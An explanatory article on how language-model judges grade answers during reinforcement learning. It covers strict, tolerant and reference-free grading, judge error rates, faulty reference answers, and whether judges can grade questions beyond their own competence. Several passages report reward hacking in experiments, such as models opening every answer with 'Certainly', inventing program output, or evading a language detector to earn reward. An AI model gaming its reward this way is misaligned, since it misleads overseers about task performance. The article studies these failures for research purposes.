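# Lenient and reference-free grading by AI judges, and the limit set by the judge's own competence

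## What do strict, tolerant and reference-free grading mean?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model answers questions, receives a score for each answer and changes so as to earn higher scores. A sum can be scored by comparing the result with the known one, and a computer program by running tests on it. Much of what people ask a chatbot can't be checked this way. For example, nobody can write a rule that recognises every good explanation of a diagnosis. Developers often have a second language model grade answers to such open-ended questions, and the instructions they give it shape what the first model learns. They can tell the grader to require agreement with an answer prepared in advance, to treat that answer as one good answer among several, or to grade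 without one.

### How a judge supplies the reward

Researchers call the model being trained the "policy" and the model that grades its answers the "judge". *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical training loop for medical and scientific questions. For each question, the policy, a small model named Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 answers, which differ because it picks words partly at random. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, scores each answer. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less. This update uses only the scores, not any explanation the judge writes. The loop repeats with the next questions.

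A score counts only in comparison with the other scores in its group. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, the policy writes eight answers to each question, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score:

advantage of an answer = its score − the average score of its group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. When all eight scores are equal, every advantage is zero. The developers discard such groups because they provide no training signal.

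### Reference answers and the reference ceiling

Developers often give the judge a reference answer, written in advance by a person or a model, to compare with the answer it is grading. In the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, experts or stronger language models wrote the reference answers. Some of the questions in *Olmo 3* came with answers that specialists had written for college examinations; for others, GPT-4.1 extracted reference answers from older training data. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a tournament in which several models answer each open-ended question and the developers rank the results to find the most suitable reference.

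An invented example shows how a reference answer can affect training. Eight coins look alike, but one is slightly heavier. The task is to give a procedure that is sure to find it with a balance scale, and fewer weighings are better. The reference answer halves the pile each time, weighing four coins against four, then two against two, then one against one, for a total of three weighings.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers. Five of them halve the pile, as the reference does. Another gives a better method, which never needs more than two weighings. The first weighing puts three coins against three and leaves two aside. If the scale balances, the second weighing compares the two left aside. If one side sinks, the second weighing compares two of the three coins from that side, and if those balance, the third is the heavy coin.

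The remaining two answers are wrong but well argued. Both correctly state that a weighing has three possible outcomes, so two weighings have nine, which is enough to tell eight coins apart. Their procedure is to weigh four coins against four, then compare two from the heavier side and, if those balance, name "the remaining coin" as the heavy one. But two coins remain, so the procedure fails in half of all cases.

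If the judge rewards only agreement with the reference, the five halving answers score 1 and the other three score 0. The average is 0.625, so each halving answer has an advantage of 0.375. The two-weighing procedure has an advantage of −0.625, the same as the wrong answers, so training makes it rarer even though it is the best answer in the group. The limit on training that comes from rewarding only agreement with the reference author is called the reference ceiling. A stronger author, or a stronger model in the author's place, raises the ceiling, but an answer beyond the author's level still scores 0.

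Grading against a reference limits the policy only when the reference is wrong, incomplete or one of several good answers, which is most likely with open-ended questions. When a question has one right answer and the reference contains it, agreeing with the reference is the same as being correct, and the policy may reach that answer by a method the reference's author never considered.

### Three instructions to a judge

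Under strict grading, the judge accepts an answer only if it agrees with the reference answer. A short instruction might read, "Accept the response if it gives the same answer as the reference. Otherwise reject it. Ignore wording and layout." Real prompts are similar. The one in *Libra* (2025) calls the reference "authoritative" and allows flexibility only in format and structure. A shorter prompt, in *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), has the judge print 1 if the response is accurate according to the ground-truth answer and 0 if it is not. On the coin question, a strict judge accepts the halving procedure and rejects both the better procedure and the flawed one, without needing to work on the puzzle.

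Tolerant grading also shows the judge the reference, but lets it accept an answer that differs from the reference or improves on it. The judge is told, "The reference is one good answer. Accept the response if it is at least as good, even if it takes another route." The judge prompt in *Olmo 3* asks for a comparison with the reference and adds that "any valid variation of the reference answer is also acceptable". For open-ended tasks, *MiniMax-M1* goes further and rewards a response more for beating the reference than for matching it. The judge returns −1 if the response is worse than the reference, 0 if it is similar and 1 if it is better.

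Now the correct two-weighing procedure can earn its reward, but so can the flawed one. Both differ from the reference, and both are supposed to take two weighings. The reference halves the pile, so it offers little help in deciding which of them works, and the judge has to trace the weighings itself.

In reference-free grading, the judge sees only the question and the answer, with an instruction such as "Accept the response if it solves the problem." One template in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives the judge a user's question and an assistant's response, and asks how well the response fulfils the user's instructions. Without a reference, even the halving procedure's grade depends on the judge's ability to confirm that the procedure works. Judges sometimes miss small errors like the one in the flawed coin procedure. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) shows an answer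 that a judge accepted even though, after a series of correct steps, its last line gives the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

*VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for judges, defines a reference-free reward as a function R(q, r) of the question q and the response r. A reference-based reward, R(q, gt, r), also takes in the ground-truth answer gt. Strict and tolerant grading are both reference-based and differ only in the wording of the judge's instructions. Experiments are needed to tell whether that wording changes the judge's verdicts.

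### Counting a judge's errors

A judge's false-accept rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-reject rate is the share of correct answers it rejects. Many papers, including *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, call these the false-positive and false-negative rates. Discrimination, which combines the two rates, is the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. In the invented counts below, three judges grade the same 100 answers, of which 60 are correct and 40 are wrong.

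| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False-reject rate | False-accept rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 45 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 25% | 10% | 75% − 10% = 65 points |
| Generous | 57 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 5% | 40% | 95% − 40% = 55 points |
| Accepts everything | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 0% | 100% | 100% − 100% = 0 |

The cautious and the generous judge each grade 81 out of 100 answers correctly, so they have the same accuracy, but they would train a policy differently. The generous judge accepts 12 correct answers that the cautious one rejects, but it also accepts 12 more wrong ones. Because the set has fewer wrong answers than correct ones, the 12 wrong answers are a larger share of all wrong answers than the 12 correct answers are of all correct ones, so discrimination falls.

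If an accepted answer scores 1 and a rejected answer 0 during training, the average score of correct answers is the share of them that the judge accepts, and the same holds for wrong answers. Discrimination is the difference between these two averages, and subtracting the group's average from every score doesn't change it. When the difference is zero, correct answers earn no more on average than wrong ones, so the verdict carries no information about correctness. A positive difference doesn't guarantee that training will improve the answers, because it is measured only on the answers the policy currently writes. The policy may later drift towards the particular wrong answers that the judge accepts, which is a form of reward hacking (earning more reward without doing the task better).

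### Two meanings of "strict"

Many judges return a number, such as the probability that an answer is correct, and the developer sets an acceptance threshold, which is the lowest number at which an answer is accepted. Raising the threshold makes the judge reject more answers, both correct and incorrect, so false accepts fall and false rejects rise. The judge's ranking of the answers stays the same. Researchers often call a judge with a high threshold "strict", and this sense of the word is unrelated to references.

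Yue and Vance (2026) use it this way in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. They trained two models of seven to eight billion parameters to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know", mostly using judges that saw no reference. At the default threshold of 0.5, one of these judges, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted 70–80% of the answers that the models gave before training, many of them wrong. The researchers therefore raised each judge's threshold until it accepted only 50% or 35% of those answers. At the 35% setting, the Qwen judge rejected every answer it scored at 0.98 or below, including "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, which it had given a probability of 0.96. In terms of the three instructions above, this is reference-free grading with a high threshold.

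OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide for customers who evaluate or fine-tune models, puts the grading instruction and the pass threshold in separate fields. Under its sample instruction, the judge gives 1 if the answer and the reference match exactly, 0.5 if they are somewhat similar in meaning, and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.8, only exact matches would pass. Lowering it to 0.4 would let partial matches pass too, without any change to the instruction.

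An experiment's finding about "strict" judges may concern their threshold for acceptance or their use of a reference, and evidence about one is not evidence about the other. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) makes a similar distinction by measuring how far an explanation shifts a judge's criterion for acceptance and, separately, how much it changes the judge's ability to tell right from wrong.

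### What developers use

Developers' documents describe grading both with and without a reference, often within a single training run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model, which is a model trained to score responses, that does both. It checks whether a response matches the correct answer when a question has a free-form one, and uses only the question and the response when there is no correct answer, as in creative writing.

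Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) also describes rewards both with and without a reference answer, in a system covering more than 20 tasks. For the reward with a reference, the developers prompt an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to score each response against the reference answer. They chose this over fixed rules because rules reject correct answers in an unexpected form. For the reward without a reference, they trained a separate model on human preference data to give each response a single number. According to the report, this reward can handle a broader range of questions and makes the model more engaging and helpful. People like these qualities in an answer, but an answer can have them without being correct.

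*Olmo 3* uses Qwen3 32B as the judge for both of its chat rewards, one with a reference and one without. *MiniMax-M1* scores responses on a five-grade scale for consistency with the correct answer where one exists, and otherwise compares them with a model-written reference.

OpenAI also offered its graders to outside customers, but it is now withdrawing them along with the products they served. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its evaluation platform is scheduled to shut down on 30 November 2026, and active existing customers can create new fine-tuning jobs only until 6 January 2027. The guide is still a useful record of how a large developer told its customers to build a judge.

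In several of these recipes, the choice depends on whether a correct answer is available. But tolerance could help even where a reference exists, because a judge free to depart from it could reward the two-weighing procedure that strict grading suppresses. The judge must then decide whether a different procedure is better, which the reference used to settle. A judge that can trace the weighings will reward the better procedure and reject the flawed one, so training can take the policy beyond the reference author's level. To a judge that can't trace them, the two look equally good. Its reward stops guiding the policy at the level where it can no longer tell better answers from worse, called the judge's competence ceiling. This leaves open whether tolerance removes the ceiling on training or only moves it from the reference author to the judge.

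## What does a judge's tolerance change, case by case?

Telling a judge to be tolerant changes the grades of some answers and leaves others alone. The effect on an answer depends on whether it is correct and whether it matches the reference, which makes four combinations:

- The answer is correct and matches the reference, like the procedure that halves the pile of coins.
- The answer is correct but doesn't match, like the better procedure with two weighings.
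- The answer is wrong and doesn't match, like the flawed procedure with two weighings.
- The answer is wrong but matches, which happens only when the reference itself is wrong.

Strict grading gives a score of 0 to both kinds of non-matching answer, so it can't steer the policy towards the better coin procedure and away from the flawed one.

A tolerant judge still accepts answers that match the reference, at least as long as it treats the reference as correct. It has to assess the non-matching answers itself. Let t be the share of correct non-matching answers that it accepts, and f the share of wrong ones it accepts. Under strict grading, t and f are both zero.

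### What t − f measures

On the non-matching answers alone, the judge's discrimination is t − f, which equals the average advantage of the correct answers minus that of the wrong ones.

Five of the eight answers to the coin question use halving and score 1 each. If t is 0.8 and f is 0.1, the group's average is (5 + 0.8 + 2 × 0.1) / 8 = 0.75. The better procedure then has an average advantage of +0.05 and the flawed one −0.65, whereas strict grading gave both −0.625. If f is 0.5 instead, the group's average rises to 0.85. The better procedure's average advantage is then −0.05 and the flawed one's −0.35, so training makes even the better procedure slightly rarer.

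The halving answers have the highest advantage in both cases. A judge that only accepts or rejects can at best give an improved answer the same score as the reference. To score it higher, the judge needs a scale like the one in *MiniMax-M1*, which gives a higher reward for beating the reference than for matching it.

Among answers that don't match the reference, the reward's only information about correctness is t − f. The reference may help the judge examine a different answer, for instance by showing what a full solution covers, but it doesn't settle whether that answer is right. So t − f measures the judge's own competence, which tends to be higher when the judge is better able to solve the question.

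Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive what such a difference does over a training run. They write p for the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly and J for the checker's discrimination. In their simplest case, p changes at the rate

−η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides whether wrong answers become rarer or more common. When J is 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect checker. When it is zero, training has no direction. On a question where no answer matches the reference, a tolerant judge's J is exactly t − f.

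To test the formula, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on Python problems and randomly flipped some of the test verdicts on its programs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on its first attempt. After two passes through the training data, it solved 20.8% with accurate verdicts, 18.6% with J at 0.7, 13.4% with J at zero and 0.16% with J at −0.1. Both the formula and the experiment assume that errors are random, so the model gains nothing by writing one kind of wrong answer instead of another.

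### An illustration with 100 answers

The counts below are invented. A policy writes 100 answers to a range of questions, and the table shows how many answers of each kind each of the three judges accepts. Both tolerant judges accept 80% of the correct answers that don't match the reference, but they accept different numbers of wrong answers.

| | Strict | Tolerant, t = 0.8, f = 0.1 | Tolerant, t = 0.8, f = 0.5 |
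|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, matching (50) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Correct, not matching (10) | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong, not matching (35) | 0 | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| Wrong, matching a wrong reference (5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| All accepted answers | 55 | 66.5 | 80.5 |
| Correct answers among them | 50 | 58 | 58 |
| Discrimination | 71 points | 75 points | 40 points |

Tolerance adds eight correct answers whether f is 0.1 or 0.5, but it also adds 3.5 wrong ones at 0.1 and 17.5 at 0.5. The extra wrong answers outnumber the extra correct ones once f exceeds 8/35, or about 0.23.

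Discrimination drops below the strict judge's level sooner, at an f of about 0.15, because wrong answers are again the smaller group. At an f of 0.2, for example, tolerance leads the judge to accept eight more correct answers and only seven more wrong ones, yet discrimination falls to 67 points.

These break-even points depend on how many correct answers strict grading marks wrong. When a question has a single right answer and the reference contains it, strict grading marks no correct answers wrong, so tolerance can only add errors.

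A reference-free judge has to assess all 100 answers itself. If it accepts 80% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones, it accepts 48 of 60 and 4 of 40, and its discrimination is 70 points. It rejects most of the answers that repeat the reference's mistakes, but it also rejects 10 of the 50 correct answers that a reference would have confirmed. If it accepts half of the wrong answers instead of 10%, its discrimination falls to 30 points.

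### Why t − f may shrink as the policy improves

A judge's t and f depend on whose answers it grades. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models grade one another's answers without a reference, on questions whose correct answers the researchers knew. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so f rose from 0.32 to 0.83. The share of correct answers accepted, t, was already high and rose only slightly with the strength of the model that wrote them. Even if the judge had accepted every correct answer from Qwen3-32B, t − f would have been only 0.17.

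The researchers trace this to the kinds of mistakes models make. Weak models often contradict themselves or make errors that are easy to see on the surface. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the whole solution reads well. A separate model that searched the answers for surface errors found fewer in those from stronger models.

Harder questions can also lower t. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often write their own solution and compare the answer with it, and that they may reject a correct answer when their solution is wrong. A policy that improves enough to move on to harder questions could therefore lower t and raise f at the same time.

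This evidence compares different models, not one model at successive stages of training, and the judges had no reference. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, treats the same drift as still a hypothesis for judges that have a reference.

Tolerance becomes more useful as the policy improves, because a larger share of the non-matching answers is correct. Suppose that the 45 non-matching answers in the illustration become 20 correct and 25 wrong. With t still at 0.8, tolerance adds 16 correct answers, and it adds more wrong answers than correct ones only if f exceeds 0.64. But the reward still distinguishes correct from wrong non-matching answers only by t − f, so a better mix doesn't make up for a judge that can no longer tell them apart.

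### Correct answers that strict checkers reject

Strict grading often rejects correct answers, especially when a rule-based program does the comparing. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest audit in the survey. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each, then examined some 226,000 answers that Prime Verifier, a widely used program, had rejected. Two language models regraded these against the reference, and an answer counted as correct only if both models judged it correct. By this count, 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct. A manual check of 200 of them found one mistake.

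This figure is a share of the rejected answers, so it is not a false-reject rate, which is a share of the correct ones. In the illustration, 10 of the strict judge's 45 rejections are correct answers (22%), while its false-reject rate is 10 out of 60 correct answers (17%). Gupta and Joshi report false-reject rates for rule-based checkers of 7–14% in mathematics on average, and 42–65% in general science.

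Most of the wrongly rejected answers in the audit agreed with the reference in substance. They were usually rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation, such as when one used an interval and the other an inequality. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a problem about the tension in a rope. The model answered P/(3√6), the reference was √6P/18, and the benchmark's program gave no credit even though the two expressions are equal.

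A judge can recover such answers without being tolerant if it still requires agreement with the reference but recognises agreement better. Xu and colleagues do this by using a small language model to recheck the answers the program rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that training with it adds 2.6 to 2.8 points and takes 6% more time per step. The 38.5% is therefore strong evidence against crude matching, but weak evidence that policies often write something better than the reference.

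Wrong rejections mostly slow training. In one of the training runs that Xu and colleagues examined, the program marked every answer wrong for 50% of the questions in the early stages, while the language models did so for only 35%. The policy received only zeros on the questions that made up the difference, even though they had correct answers to learn from. In this study the wrong rejections slowed learning and also left the policy somewhat less accurate at the end.

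### References that are wrong or incomplete

When a reference is wrong, strict grading rewards only answers that match the error and rejects every correct answer. Its discrimination on that question is negative, so according to Rad and colleagues' formula, training pushes the policy towards the reference's error.

Many hard questions written by experts have faulty reference answers. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 such questions that developers use to test leading models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had specialists check each question with the help of several models. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions repaired only the question or the explanation, not the reference answer. Most of the defective reference answers were simply incorrect.

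One of these questions concerned speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. The question was how often the second model would accept the draft if the two were identical. The reference answer was less than 100% of the time, because of small numerical differences between computer chips' operations. In theory the rate is 100%, so a strict judge would have rejected the correct answer.

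On the items where Zhai and colleagues corrected the question or the reference answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and the other models gained 30 to 40 points.

In physics, Ansari and colleagues had specialists review 308 apparent errors by leading models on six benchmarks. The specialists attributed 194 to a faulty question or reference, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. These proportions don't apply to all questions, because for four of the benchmarks the specialists reviewed only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. Even so, Ansari and colleagues removed 86 of all 202 questions in the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam as faulty.

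Estimates of the error rate in the exam's other subjects vary. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports an audit by the research company FutureHouse and notes that the exam's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the exam, later found an error rate of 18% in its own check. For older and easier material, Gupta and Joshi cite wrong references for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database questions.

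Tolerance only partly makes up for a wrong reference. A judge with a t of 0.8 gives the correct answer 0.8 on average, but if it trusts the reference, it gives 1 to an answer that repeats the mistake. To score the correct answer higher, the judge would have to overrule the reference, which takes more competence and confidence than accepting a second good answer. Checking the references is safer when developers have the resources to do it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, researchers replaced references with the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the references and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them, and rechecking the references was the only remedy that worked.

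### What false accepts do to training

False accepts do more damage than false rejects, even when the judge's discrimination is the same. Rad and colleagues compared two checkers with a discrimination of 0.3. One rejected 70% of correct programs and accepted no wrong ones, and the model trained with it reached 16.0%. The other accepted 70% of wrong programs and rejected no correct ones, and the model trained with it reached 14.6%.

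Language models used as checkers often lean towards the more harmful error, accepting wrong answers. In a comparison on school-competition mathematics that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If the language model's rates held for the non-matching answers in the illustration, a tolerant judge would accept about eight more correct answers and twelve more wrong ones. However, one reward model in the survey leaned the other way, accepting 2.0% of wrong answers and rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

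The damage also depends on which wrong answers the judge accepts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always compute correctly. Training with an accurate checker raised the models' accuracy from about 20% to about 90%. The researchers then planted errors in the checker and tracked both the reward and the true accuracy.

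Random errors mostly delayed learning, and so did systematic false rejects. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to fool the language detector. Both then improved at the sums.

Systematic false accepts were worse. When the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word. It still did mostly correct arithmetic, but its accuracy stopped improving early because every answer earned full reward. When the accepted word was "python", the model learned to write what looked like a computer program and then invent its output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker.

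To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured whether an accurate checker would have scored answers containing a trigger higher or lower than other answers to the same question. They repeated the experiment with many short phrases as triggers. Common phrases led to collapse if they were associated with worse answers and to a plateau if they were associated with better ones. Rare phrases associated with worse answers tended to disappear before they did harm.

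The false-accept rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. In one experiment, the checker accepted wrong results within a certain distance above or below the true one. The researchers then halved this range so that the checker accepted errors in only one direction, either too high or too low. This lowered the initial false-accept rate, but the models ended up less accurate, probably because a one-sided range rewards consistently over- or underestimating.

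A tolerant judge's f has the same weakness when used as a forecast. In the illustration, an f of 0.1 means the judge accepts 3.5 of the 35 wrong non-matching answers. If the accepted answers have nothing in common, the policy can't learn to produce more of them. But if they all rest on a confident counting argument like the one in the flawed coin procedure, training makes such arguments more common and f rises, as has happened with real judges. A strict judge that compares answers reliably is much less vulnerable to this, because it rewards a wrong answer only when the answer matches a wrong reference.

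The experiments used simple sums and planted triggers, so they show what systematic errors can do but not how often real judges cause a collapse. They also suggest that occasional accurate checking helps only up to a point. When the researchers used an accurate checker at every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. To prevent the collapse, they had to use it at every second step, and even then the model usually kept the trigger in its answers, alongside correct reasoning.

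## Can a judge grade a question it cannot answer?

When an answer differs from the reference, the reward is useful only if the judge can tell whether the answer is correct. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so a judge may be able to grade questions it can't answer, and its rewards could then train a policy to outperform it. But a judge may be no better at grading than at answering, just as a student who can't answer an exam question can't be trusted to mark it without an answer key. In that case, its rewards can improve the policy only to about the judge's own level.

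### When checking is easier than solving

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97 with a single multiplication. Similarly, the two-weighing procedure for the coin puzzle takes an idea to find but only patience to check. The judge traces eight cases, one for each coin that could be heavy, with at most two weighings in each. Checking the flawed procedure the same way, the judge finds the error on reaching a case where the heavy coin is one of the two that never get a second weighing.

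The answers in these examples contain everything the judge needs to test them, but a bare answer to a factual question doesn't. For example, international accounting rules allow a simplified treatment of leases of up to 12 months. Someone who doesn't know the rule can't tell from the answer alone whether "12 months" or "18 months" is right. A judge that can't look up the answer has to know it already to check it. The result of a long calculation is almost as hard to check when the working isn't shown, because the judge has to repeat the calculation.

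Some claims are harder to check than to make. Anyone can claim that a procedure is the fastest possible, but a judge has to rule out every faster one to confirm it. A short argument does this for the coins, because one weighing has only three outcomes, too few to tell eight coins apart, but most open-ended questions have no such argument.

The definitions in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of language models as checkers, help explain why the difficulty varies. Each problem has a set of correct solutions, and a solver has to produce only one of them. A verifier receives a proposed solution and should return 1 if it belongs to the set and 0 otherwise. It therefore has to classify any answer it receives, including answers it would never have written.

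If a question has only one correct answer and the judge knows it, the judge can grade every response by comparing it with that answer. Open-ended questions have many correct answers, and knowing one may not help the judge much in recognizing the others. A lenient judge, which can accept answers that differ from its reference, has this problem even when the reference is correct.

### Testing the exam comparison

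In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested the exam comparison on 200 questions with clear right answers. They took 40 from the mathematics and reasoning parts of MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots. GPT-4 had written the reference answers to these, and 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 and concluded that its corners lay on a line, when the area is 3. The researchers corrected these references by hand. They also worked with experts to write 160 new questions on business and finance, with reference answers, spending about an hour on each.

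Six models, ranging from the small Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o, answered every question, which gave 1,200 responses. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each response using the human-written reference, and they marked a response incorrect if it contained any error. The researchers dropped the responses on which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

Five of the models then served as judges. In single grading, the judge accepted or rejected one response. In pairwise grading, it chose between two responses to the same question, exactly one of which was correct. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted a tie if the judge's choice changed with the order. The judges had also answered the questions, so the researchers knew which ones each judge could answer.

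The judge saw either no reference or one of four kinds: its own answer, the human reference, the human reference with a planted error, or a reference answer to a different question.

The study measures how well judges and analysts agree with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which the two agree, and pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance, given how often each accepts an answer. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

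The invented judges from earlier graded 60 correct and 40 wrong answers. The one that accepts everything agrees with the truth on 60 of the 100 answers, but so would random verdicts with the same acceptance rate, so its kappa is 0. The cautious judge gets 81 right, while random verdicts with its acceptance rate would average 49.8, so its kappa is (0.81 − 0.498) / (1 − 0.498), or 0.62. Kappa measured against the truth always has the same sign as discrimination, and the two are equal when half of the answers are correct.

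The table shows kappa for pairwise grading, which makes for a cleaner comparison because every pair contains one correct response.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own answer | Could answer: human reference | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: own answer | Could not answer: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
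| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Phi 4 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

When GPT-4o used its own answers as references, its kappa was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.14 on questions it couldn't. If there were no ties, GPT-4o would have chosen the correct response in 89% and 57% of pairs, respectively. The margin of error on the kappa of 0.14 is 0.17, so GPT-4o may have done no better than guessing on questions it couldn't answer.

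With a human reference, GPT-4o's kappa on the questions it had got wrong was 0.80, almost as high as on the rest. Its difficulty grading those questions without a reference therefore came mostly from lacking the correct answer, rather than from the questions being harder for anyone to grade. The 0.80 may be somewhat inflated, because the analysts had used the same references when they marked the responses.

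Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest judge, is an exception. Without a reference, it agreed very little with the analysts, whether or not it had answered the question correctly. A model can evidently answer a question correctly and still be unable to grade other answers to it.

An overall score can hide this dependence. Llama 3.3 70B answered 85% of the MT-Bench questions correctly but only 46% of the finance questions. A developer who tested it as a judge on the MT-Bench questions alone would mostly see how it grades when it knows the answer.

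### What a correct reference adds

In single grading, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references reached a kappa of 0.63, while the much larger GPT-4o reached 0.48 without references and 0.52 with its own answers as references. In pairwise grading, Qwen scored 0.56, which was higher than GPT-4o without references (0.47) but lower than GPT-4o with its own answers (0.64).

Krumdick and colleagues suggest that a correct reference simplifies the task because the judge can compare responses with it instead of having to find the answer. Comparing still takes some skill. The researchers also tried choosing whichever response was most similar to the reference according to embedding models, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. The best of these reached a kappa of 0.38, below the 0.50 of the weakest judge with a human reference but more than twice the kappa of Qwen 2.5 7B without a reference.

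Whether the reference is correct matters more than whether a person wrote it. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the researchers compared human references with GPT-4o's answers, which people had checked. Kappa was 0.69 with the human references and 0.61 with the checked answers, a difference within the margin of error. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a wrong one. Developers can therefore have a model write the references and pay people only to check them, but those people must be able to tell whether an answer is correct.

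Wrong references hurt grading by making judges reject correct responses, though a judge occasionally noticed the error and overruled the reference. Reference answers to unrelated questions did not cause this problem. When a judge can't answer a question, a plausible but wrong reference may be worse than none.

Judges also accepted wrong answers more often when the answers were their own, whatever reference they saw. The gap was largest when they had no reference or used their own answer as one, and human references narrowed it. This is a particular risk in training when the policy and the judge are versions of the same model, since they are likely to make the same mistakes.

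### Does the link hold for individual questions?

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about how closely grading depends on answering. They tested 11 judges on 21 tasks, including multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects from the MMLU Pro benchmark, school mathematics and open-ended conversation. Three other models, mostly weaker than the judges, answered 100 questions from each task. The judges then accepted or rejected these answers, at first without a reference.

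Across whole datasets, the models that answered more questions correctly were also better judges. Every judge also scored higher on the questions it could answer. The measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are accepted. On MMLU Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89 out of 100 on questions it had answered correctly and 33 on the others.

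Lin and colleagues attribute much of this gap to judges' tendency to accept answers, rather than to what the judges know. On MMLU Pro, the share of answers judges accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. A lenient judge does well when most answers are correct, whether or not it knows the subject. The weaker models also tend to fail the questions the judge gets wrong, so most answers to those questions are wrong and a lenient judge makes more grading errors.

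To remove this effect, the researchers recorded whether the judge had answered each question correctly and whether its verdict on the other model's answer was right. They then calculated the partial correlation between the two, which leaves out the linear effect of whether the graded answer was correct. A value of 0 means that no link remains, and 1 means a perfect link. The partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and above 0.5 in none. The researchers conclude that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to answer.

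That conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. When both outcomes are yes or no, the correlation can be low even if the difference between groups is large. Suppose a judge can answer 75% of the questions, and its verdicts are right on 90% of those and 65% of the rest. The correlation is only 0.29, yet the judge errs three and a half times as often on the questions it can't answer. If a policy trains on questions beyond the judge's level, the relevant figure is the judge's error rate on those questions.

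The pairwise results from Krumdick and colleagues also suggest that a judge's knowledge matters apart from its leniency. A habit of accepting answers can't help or hurt a judge choosing between one correct and one wrong response. Yet without a reference, Phi 4's kappa fell from 0.60 on questions it could answer to 0.22 on those it couldn't, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.51 to 0.28. Lin and colleagues avoided pairwise grading because it resembles a multiple-choice question, which may push the judge into solving the problem. If so, the pairwise results would overstate the link between answering and grading for judges that grade one answer at a time, as many training judges do.

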